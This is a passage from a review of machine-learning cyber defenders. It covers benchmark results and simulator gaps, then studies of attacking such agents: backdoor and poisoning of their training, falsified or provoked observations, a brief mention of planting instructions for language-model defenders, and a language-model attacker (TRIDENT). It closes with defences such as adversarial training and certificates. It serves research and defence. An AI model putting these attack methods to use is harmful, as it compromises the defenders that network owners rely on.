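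Unlike two other versions of their design, that agent could not adapt to new networks, because it combined the machines' data in a fixed order. When the researchers renumbered all the machines in CAGE 2, its average score fell to −1,950.72, about as bad as choosing actions at random. The scores of the two adaptable versions changed by less than 2%. On the original CAGE 2 network, the adaptable versions had total scores of −60.14 and −62.08, compared with −54.57 for CardiffUni, so they traded a little performance for much better generalisation.

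The adaptable design also worked in Yawning Titan, the simple network simulator. King and colleagues trained an agent on one random network of 40 machines and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. It scored 0.9955 out of 1, while the better of two earlier methods that use a fixed list of inputs scored 0.2047. The design accepts larger networks but may defend them badly. Its results declined on networks of more than about 50 machines, and in CAGE 2 the adaptable agents struggled when eight extra user machines nearly doubled the number of places to attack.

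Dudman and Bull take a different approach with TERLA, a set of extensions to an ordinary PPO agent. A graph neural network reduces the state of a computer network of any size to 70 numbers. The policy then picks one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a simple rule uses the alerts to find that host. The number of actions stays the same as the computer network grows.

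Dudman and Bull tested TERLA in CAGE 4. Five separately trained TERLA agents scored −2,773, about the same as ordinary PPO's −2,825. A single agent trained across all the network's segments did better, at −2,048, probably because it gained experience in every segment. TERLA agents acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO, and so caused less disruption for a similar result. But these scores are far below KEEP's, and Dudman and Bull showed transfer only between segments of the same simulated network.

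Even the order of turns can affect an agent's score. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested this in MiniCAGE, a lightweight copy of CAGE 2. Agents that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 in that order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained in the opposite order fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was switched. Attackers and defenders don't take turns on a real network, so a defender should at least train with both orders.

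### Eleven common faults

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to cybersecurity. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 faults.

| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear description of the states, actions, rewards or transitions | 6% | 53% |
| A model that does not fit the security task | 26% | 9% |
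| No allowance for what the agent cannot see | 30% | 30% |
| Missing training settings | 32% | 36% |
| No analysis of variation between trained agents | 58% | 9% |
| No evidence that learning had levelled off before training ended | 42% | 29% |
| No good reason to prefer reinforcement learning to other methods | 12% | 32% |
| Gains that may come from the set-up and not from learning | 23% | 27% |
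| An oversimplified test environment | 18% | 23% |
| Assumptions that would not hold in practice | 15% | 14% |
| No allowance for changes in attackers or networks | 35% | 20% |

Every paper had at least two of these faults. The average was 5.8 per paper counting partial cases, and about three counting only clear ones. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous cyber defence, and the review left out systems with several learning agents, so it does not measure how common the faults are in work on CAGE 4. But the audit of KEEP shows why the most common clear fault matters, since a researcher who had trained only one agent might have reported −190 or −317, depending on luck.

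### Two parts of the sim-to-real gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated world, including its machines, software, users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from turning that world into a learning problem. Designers must decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how events fit into steps, and what earns a reward.

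CAGE has both virtualisation and modelling problems. Its attacker never pauses, unlike real intruders, which is a virtualisation problem. Most of the faults in CAGE 4's scoring are modelling problems. For example, the observation leaves out whether an agent is busy, and the reward penalises work that never happens. Running real software on the simulated machines would not fix either fault. A well-chosen reward is also little help if the simulated users never do anything that looks suspicious, because the agent will not learn to tolerate harmless oddities.

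However, Hicks and colleagues advise starting with a small problem that keeps the important causes and effects, checking it against real software, and then adding complexity. They warn that a simulator of medium realism can include unnecessary detail and still fail to match the real network. They also report that a British attempt to move an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a system with virtual machines and physical hardware, had some success but took a great deal of engineering.

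Attacking agents can also perform worse in a simulator they weren't trained in. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained attackers between simulators without retraining them. The attackers lost no performance between closely matched simulators, but in another case their win rate fell from 60.5% in the original simulator to 45.2% in the new one.

### Tests with real software

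An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, so it can reveal problems that don't appear in a simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original CybORG report for a success rate of only 66% when policies moved from the simulator to a matching emulator. Some later tests have gone better, with the water-tank policy and Hammar and Li's recovery agents, both described earlier, also working on small test systems outside the simulator.

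*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers trained agents in a simulator, then placed them in an emulated network of 37 virtual machines at a Swedish defence research facility. An automated tool attacked for two hours while simulated users worked. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other subnets. Like KEEP, the agents used a graph and could handle a changing number of machines.

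One trained agent consistently kept the combined harm from attacks and disruption lower than a hand-written defender did, and it stopped the attacker from completing its route. The hand-written defender also blocked the attack, but it reacted to every alert and disrupted far more of the network. Five people with experience of analysing logs did best, mainly because they handled false alarms better. These results are good evidence that a policy can learn something useful in a simulator and apply it elsewhere, but we shouldn't assume that a trained agent will make better decisions than a person who has time to look. Nyberg and colleagues tested only one network, but the earlier emulated tests they found all had fewer than ten machines.

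Du and Kiekintveld trained their agent directly on an emulated network, without a simulator. The network had eight machines, realistic user activity and two scripted attackers. One attacker left as soon as it suspected deception, while the other carried on if the target looked valuable. The agent took a step every five seconds. At that speed, the 30,000 runs that ACDZero needed in CAGE 4 would take more than two years.

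To learn faster, the agent built its own model of the network and practised mostly in runs generated by that model. The model separated the effects of the agent's actions from ordinary user activity and estimated which attacker was present. After three days of training, the agent had about half the loss of two standard reinforcement learning methods with the same computing budget. Those methods usually need far more experience, so the result shows that the new agent learns efficiently, but not that training on an emulated network produces a better defender than training in a good simulator. Du and Kiekintveld also left out attackers who adapt to the defender or attack its learning.

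Neither test involved real intruders or people who depended on the network for their work. Some organisations already use playbooks that isolate or rebuild machines automatically, but Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

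## How can an attacker defeat a machine-learning defender?

The defenders in the CAGE challenges were scored against attackers that keep following a script even when it fails. An adaptive attacker instead looks for situations that the defender handles badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) list making agents harder to exploit as one of three open problems for learned cyber defence, along with the vast number of states a network can be in and the large number of actions available.

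### What the attacker controls

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the state the agent observes, its actions, its rewards or the model itself. For a network defender, what the attacker must control beforehand also matters.

| What the attacker controls | What they can do | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's observations | Change alerts or logs before the policy reads them | Hard if the owner protects the logs, easier for logs from machines the attacker already holds |
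| Its training data or rewards | Teach it a hidden bad habit | Needs access to the developer's systems, or an agent that keeps learning after installation |
| The agent's own host | Switch the agent off, block its orders or copy its policy | Needs a deep break-in, after which there may be little reason to fool the agent |
| Only their own behaviour on the network | Act so that accurate observations mislead the policy, or plant instructions in text that a language-model defender reads | Open to any intruder |

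Early studies of learned network defenders, including those by Yi Han and colleagues, let the attacker change observations or rewards directly. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, consider this unrealistic. A defender's observations come from logs, databases and network traffic, which its owner can protect with encryption. An attacker strong enough to rewrite them would hardly need to fool the defender's policy.

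Encryption can protect records in storage or in transit, but it cannot stop a compromised machine from sending false data. In Molina-Markham and colleagues' simulator, an intruder can replace any program on a machine they control. A user's ordinary file transfer then fails, and the failure appears in the defender's data.

An attacker who controls the agent's host can switch the agent off. The attacker can also block the agent's orders, which is harder to notice because the agent may record a machine as restored when nothing has happened. A copy of the agent's policy may be even more useful, since the attacker can practise against it elsewhere without setting off alarms.

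### Choosing what the defender sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of tampering with observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is written (S, A, B, R, p, γ). The states S, actions A, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ are familiar from the POMDP, and B limits the attacker. When the true state is s, the attacker can show the policy any state in the set B(s), which usually contains states close to s. The policy chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the network's next state depends on that action and the true state.

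Suppose a policy isolates whichever server has the most alerts. The database server is compromised and has three alerts, while the healthy mail server has two. If B(s) allows the attacker to add up to two alerts, the attacker adds both to the mail server, and the policy isolates it instead of the database server.

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of being in state s is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

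The attacker picks the false state ŝ that minimizes the defender's total reward over the current and later steps. A POMDP cannot represent this choice, because its sensors make mistakes with fixed probabilities. A sensor that is wrong 2% of the time does limited harm if the errors are random, but much more if an attacker can choose when they occur.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. Randomness can therefore help a defender under attack, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process some non-random policy is always at least as good as any random one. They also prove that sometimes no single policy is best in every state, so a designer may have to choose which states to protect.

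The possible damage depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change within B(s). Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities),

where "largest reward" ignores the sign. If the attacker can shift 1% of the probability from some actions to others and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most about 1.8 times the largest single-step reward. With a γ of 0.99, the limit is 198 times that reward. That guarantee is almost worthless, because the total values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The proof therefore says little about defenders that plan far ahead.

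Deciding what belongs in B(s) is harder for a network than for a camera image, where researchers usually allow small changes to each pixel. A reasonable choice would let an intruder change any reading from a machine they control and add connections to other machines, but not delete records kept elsewhere. B(s) would then grow as the intrusion spread. The basic model also assumes that the attacker changes only what the agent observes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this from attacks in which an opponent's actions change the environment, and the observations along with it. A network intruder's actions usually change the environment in this way.

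### Corrupting what the defender learns

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the trained agent behaves normally until it observes a certain pattern, called a trigger. It then takes an action the attacker chose in advance. For a cyber defender, that action might be to do nothing or to isolate a particular server.

In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker changes some of the recorded observations and rewards at the end of each training run. Like other early backdoor attacks, it may need rewards far outside the normal range, which are easy to detect. In a game with normal rewards between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and an older attack produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

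*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows why an attacker who keeps rewards within their normal range can't rely on changing rewards alone. Suppose a good action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the attacker's chosen action ends the run. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the good action is worth 9. The agent will still prefer it even if the attacker gives the bad action the maximum reward of 1.

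One attack changes the training record of what the agent did. It finds steps that led to high rewards, adds a trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with one the attacker chose. The agent learns that this action works well whenever the trigger is present. The tests covered Atari games, simplified driving and network defence. On several of these tasks, the trained agent took the attacker's action every time it observed the trigger, with little loss of ordinary performance.

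The trigger can also be another agent's behaviour. *BACKDOORL* (2021) demonstrates this in competitive games, where an opponent triggers the backdoor by acting in a certain way. An attacker who had poisoned a cyber defender in this way could later activate the backdoor with an unusual series of ordinary connections, without tampering with the defender's sensors.

An average score in a simulator would be a poor way to detect a backdoor, because the attacker designs the backdoor to leave that score unchanged.

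### Misleading with ordinary actions

In indirect manipulation, the attacker uses machines they already control to generate real events that mislead the defender's policy. The sensors work properly and the logs are accurate. Molina-Markham and colleagues divide the attacker's task into deciding which observations would mislead the defender most and finding actions likely to produce them.

Researchers tested a simple form of mimicry on a simulated network of ten machines. The intruder tried to steal a valuable file, and the defender could isolate machines or move them to a fake network. Against an intruder using known tactics, some defenders learned to let the theft happen in the fake network. When the intruder could also take actions that resembled those of normal users, the defender failed to learn a useful policy, and the intruder got the real file most of the time.

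The deception happened during the defender's training, so the experiment shows a kind of poisoning, not how easily an intruder could fool a trained agent. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) attributes such failures to training on "only one game", with no attacker who targets the defender.

### An early test in CAGE 2

Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, tested whether an attacker could mislead a trained defender solely through the attacker's own behaviour. Meijer trained the defender with PPO for four million steps against CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, with ordinary users on the network. The penalty for restoring a machine was raised from 1 to 5 because an earlier version of the defender had spent nearly half its actions on restores. Meijer then kept the policy fixed, imagining a product that many customers install and that an attacker could practise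 against without knowing how it works inside.

The attacker also learned with PPO. It first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored the network, and learned to disrupt the critical server within 25 steps. Against the trained defender, it could not get beyond the first subnet. It then trained against that defender for another two million steps. The table shows the results over 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

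| Attacker | Defender's average score | Attacker gained administrator control of the server | Defender prevented disruption of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker took over the server in almost every run, but the defender often restored it just before the attacker could disrupt it. Each run had a limited number of steps, a constraint real intruders rarely face. When Meijer extended the runs to 150 steps, the share in which the defender prevented disruption fell to 49.4%.

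One of the attacker's tactics was a diversion. While it held a machine with a route to the server, it would retake a user's computer it had held before. The defender responded by restoring that computer, which gave the attacker an extra step to advance. The attacker also attacked the server from several machines, whereas the scripted attackers always used the machine on which they had found the server's address.

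Meijer found it hard to tell deliberate diversions from mistakes, and about 7% of the attacker's actions were invalid. Some of the attacker's improvement may have come from learning to get around decoys, which it had not encountered while practising against the passive defender. But it clearly needed practice against the trained defender, since it could barely move without it. The test used a defender that would have placed around twelfth in the original competition, so it does not show how the best entries would have done.

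### Getting the defender to do the damage

Resilience suffers most when an attacker provokes the defender into isolating or rebuilding healthy machines, as in the earlier example of the vehicle's brakes. On a large network, the attacker could provoke this on many machines at once.

In the earlier network of 20,000 machines, 81 compromised machines and about 8 healthy ones had two independent alerts. Suppose the intruder sets off two alerts on each of another 200 healthy machines. Only 28% of the machines with two alerts would then be compromised. If isolating a healthy machine causes 10 units of harm and isolating a compromised one prevents 9, isolating every machine with two alerts would have prevented a net 650 units or so before the false alerts, but would cause a net harm of about 1,350 units after them.

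An agent that still trusts two alerts will isolate 208 healthy machines. If it allows for the trick, it will isolate no machines on this evidence and the 81 real intrusions will continue, because the 28% chance of a real intrusion is below the 53% threshold for these costs. The attacker gains either way unless the defender has some evidence that is harder to fake.

Meijer came across a related problem by accident during early training, when the attacker repeatedly took control of the same machine and the defender repeatedly restored it. The defender lost 5 points for each restoration, as much as for leaving an intruder in control of a user's computer for 50 steps. Meijer compared this cycle to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable by overloading it, and changed the attacker's rewards so that it would pursue the critical server instead.

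Each restoration in that loop removed a real intruder, so the loop does not show that an attacker can make a defender rebuild healthy machines. Molina-Markham and colleagues list provoking specific responses among a deceptive attacker's goals, but their experiment measured stolen files. The claim that an attacker can provoke a defender into harming its own network therefore rests more on reasoning than on experiments. An attacker could do much less damage by provoking an agent that can isolate only laptops than by provoking one that can shut down a payroll server.

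### Trident: an attacker that writes its own strategy

The largest test of adaptive attacks on learned cyber defenders is *TRIDENT* (August 2026). Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues used language models to write attack programs and improved them by trial and error against trained defenders, whose policies stayed fixed throughout.

Trident has three parts. A summariser condenses the record of an earlier attack, a planner proposes a strategy, and a coder turns the strategy into a program that controls the attacker for a whole run. This takes much less compute than using a language model to choose each of the 500 actions in a CAGE 4 run.

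Training changes only the planner, a small language model with seven billion parameters. For each summary, the planner proposes eight strategies, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score rewards successes such as gaining administrator control or disrupting a service, and penalises failed attacks and faulty programs. It is calculated from the attacker's own records, so training does not require the defender's score. Programs receive a heavy penalty if they read information that a real attacker could not have, such as which machines are decoys.

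The programs replace only part of the simulators' standard attackers. In CAGE 4, they change which machines the attacker prefers, how likely it is to choose each action and how it interprets what it observes, but the original software still carries out the actions. Trident therefore finds better ways to use known attacks but does not invent new ones.

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each of five defenders. Four were CAGE 4 defenders: KEEP (which they retrained), two versions of H-MARL, and MARL. MARL is a simpler design in which each blue agent learns from its own observations. The fifth defender places decoys to protect a network of 15 machines in CyberWheel, another simulator. For comparison, the researchers also trained a plain PPO attacker against each defender. The table shows the defenders' average scores, where a lower score means a more successful attack.

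| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Points lost to Trident | Reported decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL, version 3 | −133 | −272 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| H-MARL, version 4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| CyberWheel | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

With the trained planner, the average decline for the four CAGE 4 defenders was 628%. It was 183% when the planner was the same small model without training, and 49% when it was GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Training clearly helped, but the comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because the researchers had developed their instructions around the small model.

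The strategies were fairly simple. In CAGE 4, one program prioritized machines the attacker already had access to. In CyberWheel, another stopped targeting a machine after repeated failures, which kept it away from decoys.

### How bad were the losses?

The 628% figure depends heavily on each defender's starting score. Version 4 of H-MARL lost almost twice as many points as version 3, but its percentage decline was only about a quarter as large because it was already doing badly. Averaging the four defenders' scores before calculating the decline gives 376%, which is still a severe loss.

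Version 4's starting score of −941 is also odd, because it is far worse than H-MARL Meta's published −181.62, while version 3 came close to H-MARL Expert's published score. Version 4's result may therefore be weak evidence about H-MARL at its best.

The defenders were still useful under attack. The lowest score in the table is −2,242, about a third of the loss for a CAGE 4 defender that does nothing against the standard attacker, which scores about −6,593. Doing nothing would probably score even worse against Trident.

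CyberWheel's 99% decline is even harder to interpret. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reports that the simulator gives the defender a large positive reward when the attacker hits a decoy, so much of the 4,575 points probably came from a scripted attacker that repeatedly attacked decoys. An attacker that avoids decoys can remove that reward even if it reaches no more real servers. The score can also fall below zero, so a 99% decline does not mean that the defence almost completely failed.

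Masukawa and colleagues found another sign of this problem when they trained Trident without a penalty for attacking decoys. The attacker's and defender's rewards rose together because both gained reward from each decoy attack. Adding the penalty made the attacker look for real servers.

The plain PPO attacker did as well as Trident in CyberWheel, reducing the defender's score by 101%. An attacker could therefore defeat this defender by practising against it, without using a language model. In CAGE 4, PPO did much worse than Trident, although it had more than three times as many practice steps. This may be partly because PPO had to learn which actions were valid on which machines, whereas Trident's programs could rely on more of the standard attacker's built-in rules.

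It is also unclear how much of the damage came from weaknesses particular to these defenders. The audit's hand-set attacker, which was not trained against them, raised losses about sixfold, and Trident raised version 3's loss 6.4-fold. It raised KEEP's loss about tenfold, so practice against KEEP probably helped more. Running Trident's programs against an inactive defender and a scripted one would show how much harm they do to any defence.

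All of this happened in simulators. Before the reported results, each CAGE 4 planner had practised for 2,400 runs of 500 steps against an exact copy of its target. An intruder on a real network could not fail hundreds of times without someone noticing, so they would need a copy of the defender to practise on. A copy might be easy to get if the defender is a commercial product, but much harder if it is a secret military system. The experiment also does not show whether a strategy trained against one defender works on another, which would matter to an attacker without a copy.

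Trident can lower the defender's score further than these results show. In a separate test against version 3, the researchers removed the step that repairs faulty programs. Training became unstable, and two of the three runs produced weaker attacks. But in the third, the defender's score fell to −1,358, compared with −850 for the complete system.

### Why scripted attackers hid the weaknesses

Most simulators treat the attacker as part of the environment. If J(π, c) is policy π's average score against attacker c, a benchmark reports J(π, c₀) for one scripted attacker c₀. Against an opponent who adapts, the score that matters is the lowest value of J(π, c) over all the attackers the defender might meet. The benchmark score is at least as high as that minimum, but the size of the gap cannot be determined from the benchmark score alone.

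Training makes the gap larger. A policy gets most of its practice in situations that its training attackers create, so training does little to teach it what to do elsewhere. Meijer's defender had never faced an attacker that went back to a machine it had already used, and CyberWheel's had practised against one that kept attacking decoys. A defender can still score well if the final test uses the same attackers, but even a small change in their behaviour can expose its weaknesses, as happened to CAGE 2's winner when the attackers paused now and then.

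McFadden and colleagues point out that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes an environment with fixed rules, whereas attackers change their methods in response to defences. Attackers may also gain new tools. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives CAGE 2's attacker new actions and notes that a scripted attacker has no instructions for using them. Researchers must train an attacker to exploit the new actions before they can measure the harm those actions do.

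Scripts are useful because they need few resources and let different teams repeat the same test. A defender that loses to a simple script is also certainly not ready for a skilled opponent. A trained attacker is a harder test, but it can also miss weaknesses. KEEP lost only 54% more points to the PPO attacker than to the standard one. That could have looked like reasonable robustness if Masukawa and colleagues had not also tried Trident. Version 4 of H-MARL lost fewer points to the PPO attacker than to the script.

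## What makes a machine-learning defender harder to defeat?

The defenders that lost to Trident had practised against attackers that never changed their methods. Hicks and colleagues find that most training environments likewise use "one or more fixed-strategy adversaries". The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which the agent practises under attack. At each training step, a program picks the permitted change to the agent's observation that would do the most harm. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the training procedure adjusts its policy according to the result.

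*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two early examples, both from 2017, of training agents on altered observations. Pattanaik and colleagues found that agents trained this way coped better with altered observations afterwards. Behzadan and Munir regularly added altered observations to the stored experience from which an agent learns.

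An agent trained this way is prepared only for changes of the kind and size it practised with. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the learning agent is given the size of the largest change the attacker can make, or at least an upper limit on it. On a network, that limit depends on how many machines the intruder controls, which the defender is trying to find out.

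### Two early experiments in Australia

Yi Han and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group studied how to corrupt a learned network defender and how to repair it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018), they emulated a network of 32 machines and 48 links. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller can monitor and reconfigure every connection, so an agent that works through the controller can act on the whole network.

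Han and colleagues trained two agents, using different learning methods (DDQN and A3C), to protect a critical server from an intruder who had already compromised three machines and was spreading towards it. Each agent could isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere, or do nothing. It observed 80 binary readings showing whether each machine was compromised and whether each link was on. The detector caught 90% of compromised machines and raised no false alarms. Without tampering, both agents protected the server. The DDQN agent preserved 21 machines and the A3C agent preserved 20, meaning that those machines stayed clean and could still reach the server.

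The researchers assumed that the agents would keep learning while in use, so an attacker could poison their experience. The first attack reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. This delayed learning, sometimes considerably, but the agents still found the best actions. The second falsified two readings at each step, making one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean. The attacker chose the pair that most discouraged the agent from its preferred action. The average number of preserved machines fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent.

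That attacker could see inside the agent's model and falsify any machine's reading. When the attacker could falsify readings from only four particular machines, the agents preserved fewer than half as many machines as they did without an attack. An attacker who could not see the model, and planned the attack using a substitute agent, did only slightly less damage. Tampering with only the first three steps of each training run also worked, though less well.

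Han and colleagues called their countermeasure adversarial training, although it changed the rewards rather than the observations. Whenever the agent deliberately chose an action that earned a positive reward, the defence raised that reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. They reasoned that the agent's choices are still mostly good when the poisoning starts, so a small bonus would help it keep making them. The DDQN agent became much less vulnerable to the attack with four machines. They described this result as preliminary, and had tested the bonus on only one agent against one form of attack. The bonus could also reinforce bad habits the agent had already learned.

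The second study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), used a network of 100 machines and 172 links. The attacker knew only 34 or 51 of the machines and had to train a substitute agent on that part of the network. Without tampering, the best policies preserved 92 machines when the attacker knew 34, and 82 when it knew 51. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew 51 machines and falsified up to four readings per step, choosing from eight clean machines and two compromised ones. It then compromised the critical server in almost every experiment. The 5% bonus did not work well on this network.

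The researchers replaced it with an "inversion defence", which tries to undo the tampering. Let Q(s′, a′) be the agent's estimate of the value of its preferred action a′ in the new state s′. The attacker adds false readings δ to make Q(s′ + δ, a′) as low as possible. The defence searches for a correction δ′ that makes Q(s′ + δ + δ′, a′) as high as possible. If the search succeeds, δ′ cancels δ. The agent then learns from the corrected observation.

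The defence does not know which readings the attacker can reach, so it tries every machine. It also has to guess how many readings are false, but it helped even when the guess was too low or too high. The attacker took the critical server in almost 100% of experiments without the defence and in less than 30% on average with it. When there was no attack, the agent usually still learned the best policy. Trying every machine made training much slower.

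A failure rate approaching 30% is still high for a critical server. The method is also partly circular, because it relies on the agent's own estimates, which the attacker is trying to corrupt, to determine which readings to trust. Neither study tested the countermeasure against an attacker who had adapted to it, and the 2018 paper left that test to future work. Such an attacker might choose false readings that the inversion would make worse.

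Molina-Markham and colleagues later criticised this kind of tampering as unrealistic. Research on cyber defenders has since focused more on opponents that act on the network itself, while general reinforcement learning research has continued to cover altered observations.

### Policies that change little

A policy is harder to mislead if small changes to its input barely change its actions. Designers can encourage this through regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

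ordinary training loss + κ × (largest change in action probabilities within B(s)).

B(s) is the set of false states the attacker can show when the true state is s, and κ sets how much stability matters compared with ordinary performance. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces the reasoning to Zhang and colleagues' proof that how much a policy's actions change limits its loss under attack. As explained earlier, that limit becomes almost meaningless for an agent that plans far ahead, so the penalty may help in practice without guaranteeing much.

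A stable policy also ignores some real evidence. In the earlier example, the compromised database server had three alerts and the healthy mail server had two, and the attacker could add two more. A policy that ignores two extra alerts is hard to fool in this way, but it also can't use the difference between three alerts and two. Ignoring small differences is riskier in network defence than in image recognition, because a single log entry may be the only sign of an intruder.

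Another approach, WocaR-RL, estimates how badly each action could turn out under attack and combines this with the ordinary estimate of the action's value. Suppose isolating a server is worth 8 if the alerts are accurate and −10 if an attacker has arranged them, while blocking one connection is worth 5 and 3 in the same two cases. With equal weights, isolation scores −1 and blocking scores 4, so the agent blocks the connection. The agent is therefore harder to trick into damaging its own network, but also less likely to take drastic action when the alerts are real.

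### A guarantee measured in distance

Randomised smoothing can give a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no sufficiently small change to an observation will change the agent's choice. The program makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to each, and records which action the policy prefers. The agent then takes the most common one. If that action wins with probability pA, the runner-up has probability pB, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the choice stays the same for any change smaller than

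radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. For a closer vote of 0.6 to 0.4, the radius falls to 0.06. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) therefore trains agents to widen the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, which tends to make the vote more decisive.

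The radius is a straight-line distance, which suits continuous measurements such as pixel brightness but suits alerts and logs poorly. In Han and colleagues' 2018 network, changing one reading from 0 to 1 moves the observation by a distance of 1, and changing two moves it by 1.41, so a radius of 0.32 does not cover even one false reading. To reach a radius of 1 with the same noise, the winning action would need about 99.997% of the votes. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but with σ = 1 it would push about 31% of the readings past the halfway point between 0 and 1, so the policy would get little information about the real network.

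Rescaling the data does not solve the problem. If an agent divides alert counts by 100, a radius of 0.32 covers up to 32 extra alerts on one machine, but no choice of scale captures how hard those alerts are to produce. An attacker may easily generate hundreds of harmless connections but find it nearly impossible to forge one record from a protected server.

A certificate that counts corrupted sources would fit better. Suppose nine policies each read different sensors, and seven vote to isolate a machine while two vote to wait. An attacker who controls the sensors of two policies can at most narrow the vote to five against four, so they need to control a third policy's sensors to change the decision. This assumes that the nine sets of sensors are separate. Either kind of certificate guarantees only that the decision will stay the same under attack, even if it was wrong to begin with.

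### One round of the double-oracle method

An intruder can mislead the defender through ordinary actions, without falsifying any readings. Researchers can prepare defenders for such intruders by training attackers and defenders against each other. If each side trains only against the other's latest policy, it may forget how to beat earlier ones. The double-oracle method avoids this by keeping a growing set of policies for both sides.

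Suppose a defender and an attacker each have two policies. The table gives the chance that the defender protects a critical server under each pair of policies. Each side gets a third policy later.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Defender 2 | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| Defender 3 (new) | 85% | 65% | 50% |

The first step is to find the equilibrium between the existing policies. The defender should choose at random between its policies, using Defender 1 in 40% of runs and Defender 2 in 60%. This protects the server 60% of the time against either attacker. The attacker does best by using each of its policies half the time.

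The second step is to train a best response for each side. Attacker 3 trains against the defender's 40–60 mix and cuts the defender's success rate from 60% to 35%. Defender 3 trains against the even mix of old attackers and succeeds 75% of the time. Exploitability measures how much a player could gain by switching to a better policy. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the larger of the two sides' gains, which here is the attacker's 25 percentage points.

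The third step adds both new policies, tests the new pairs in the simulator and finds the equilibrium again. Defender 3 protects the server at least 50% of the time against every attacker, and Attacker 3 holds every defender to 50% or less, so each side uses its newest policy. The defender's expected success rate has dropped from 60% to 50%, but the 60% held only against the two old attackers. The next round trains a new attacker against Defender 3, and the process ends when neither side can improve.

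If every best response is exact, this process reaches an equilibrium of the whole simulated game. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and testing every pair in the simulator takes the most computation. Lanier and colleagues therefore simulate the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and use a model to predict the results of the rest. They proved that errors in these predictions are harmless once every policy has faced the opponent's equilibrium policies in the simulator. In the example, simulating the five pairs that include Defender 3 or Attacker 3 would be enough.

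On three artificial games, their limits on the damage from estimation errors were four to six times tighter than the standard limit. With the same simulation budget, their method also found less exploitable strategies than three earlier methods. In two cyber-defence simulators, it gave the least exploitable strategies at the smallest budgets.

### Results for cyber defenders

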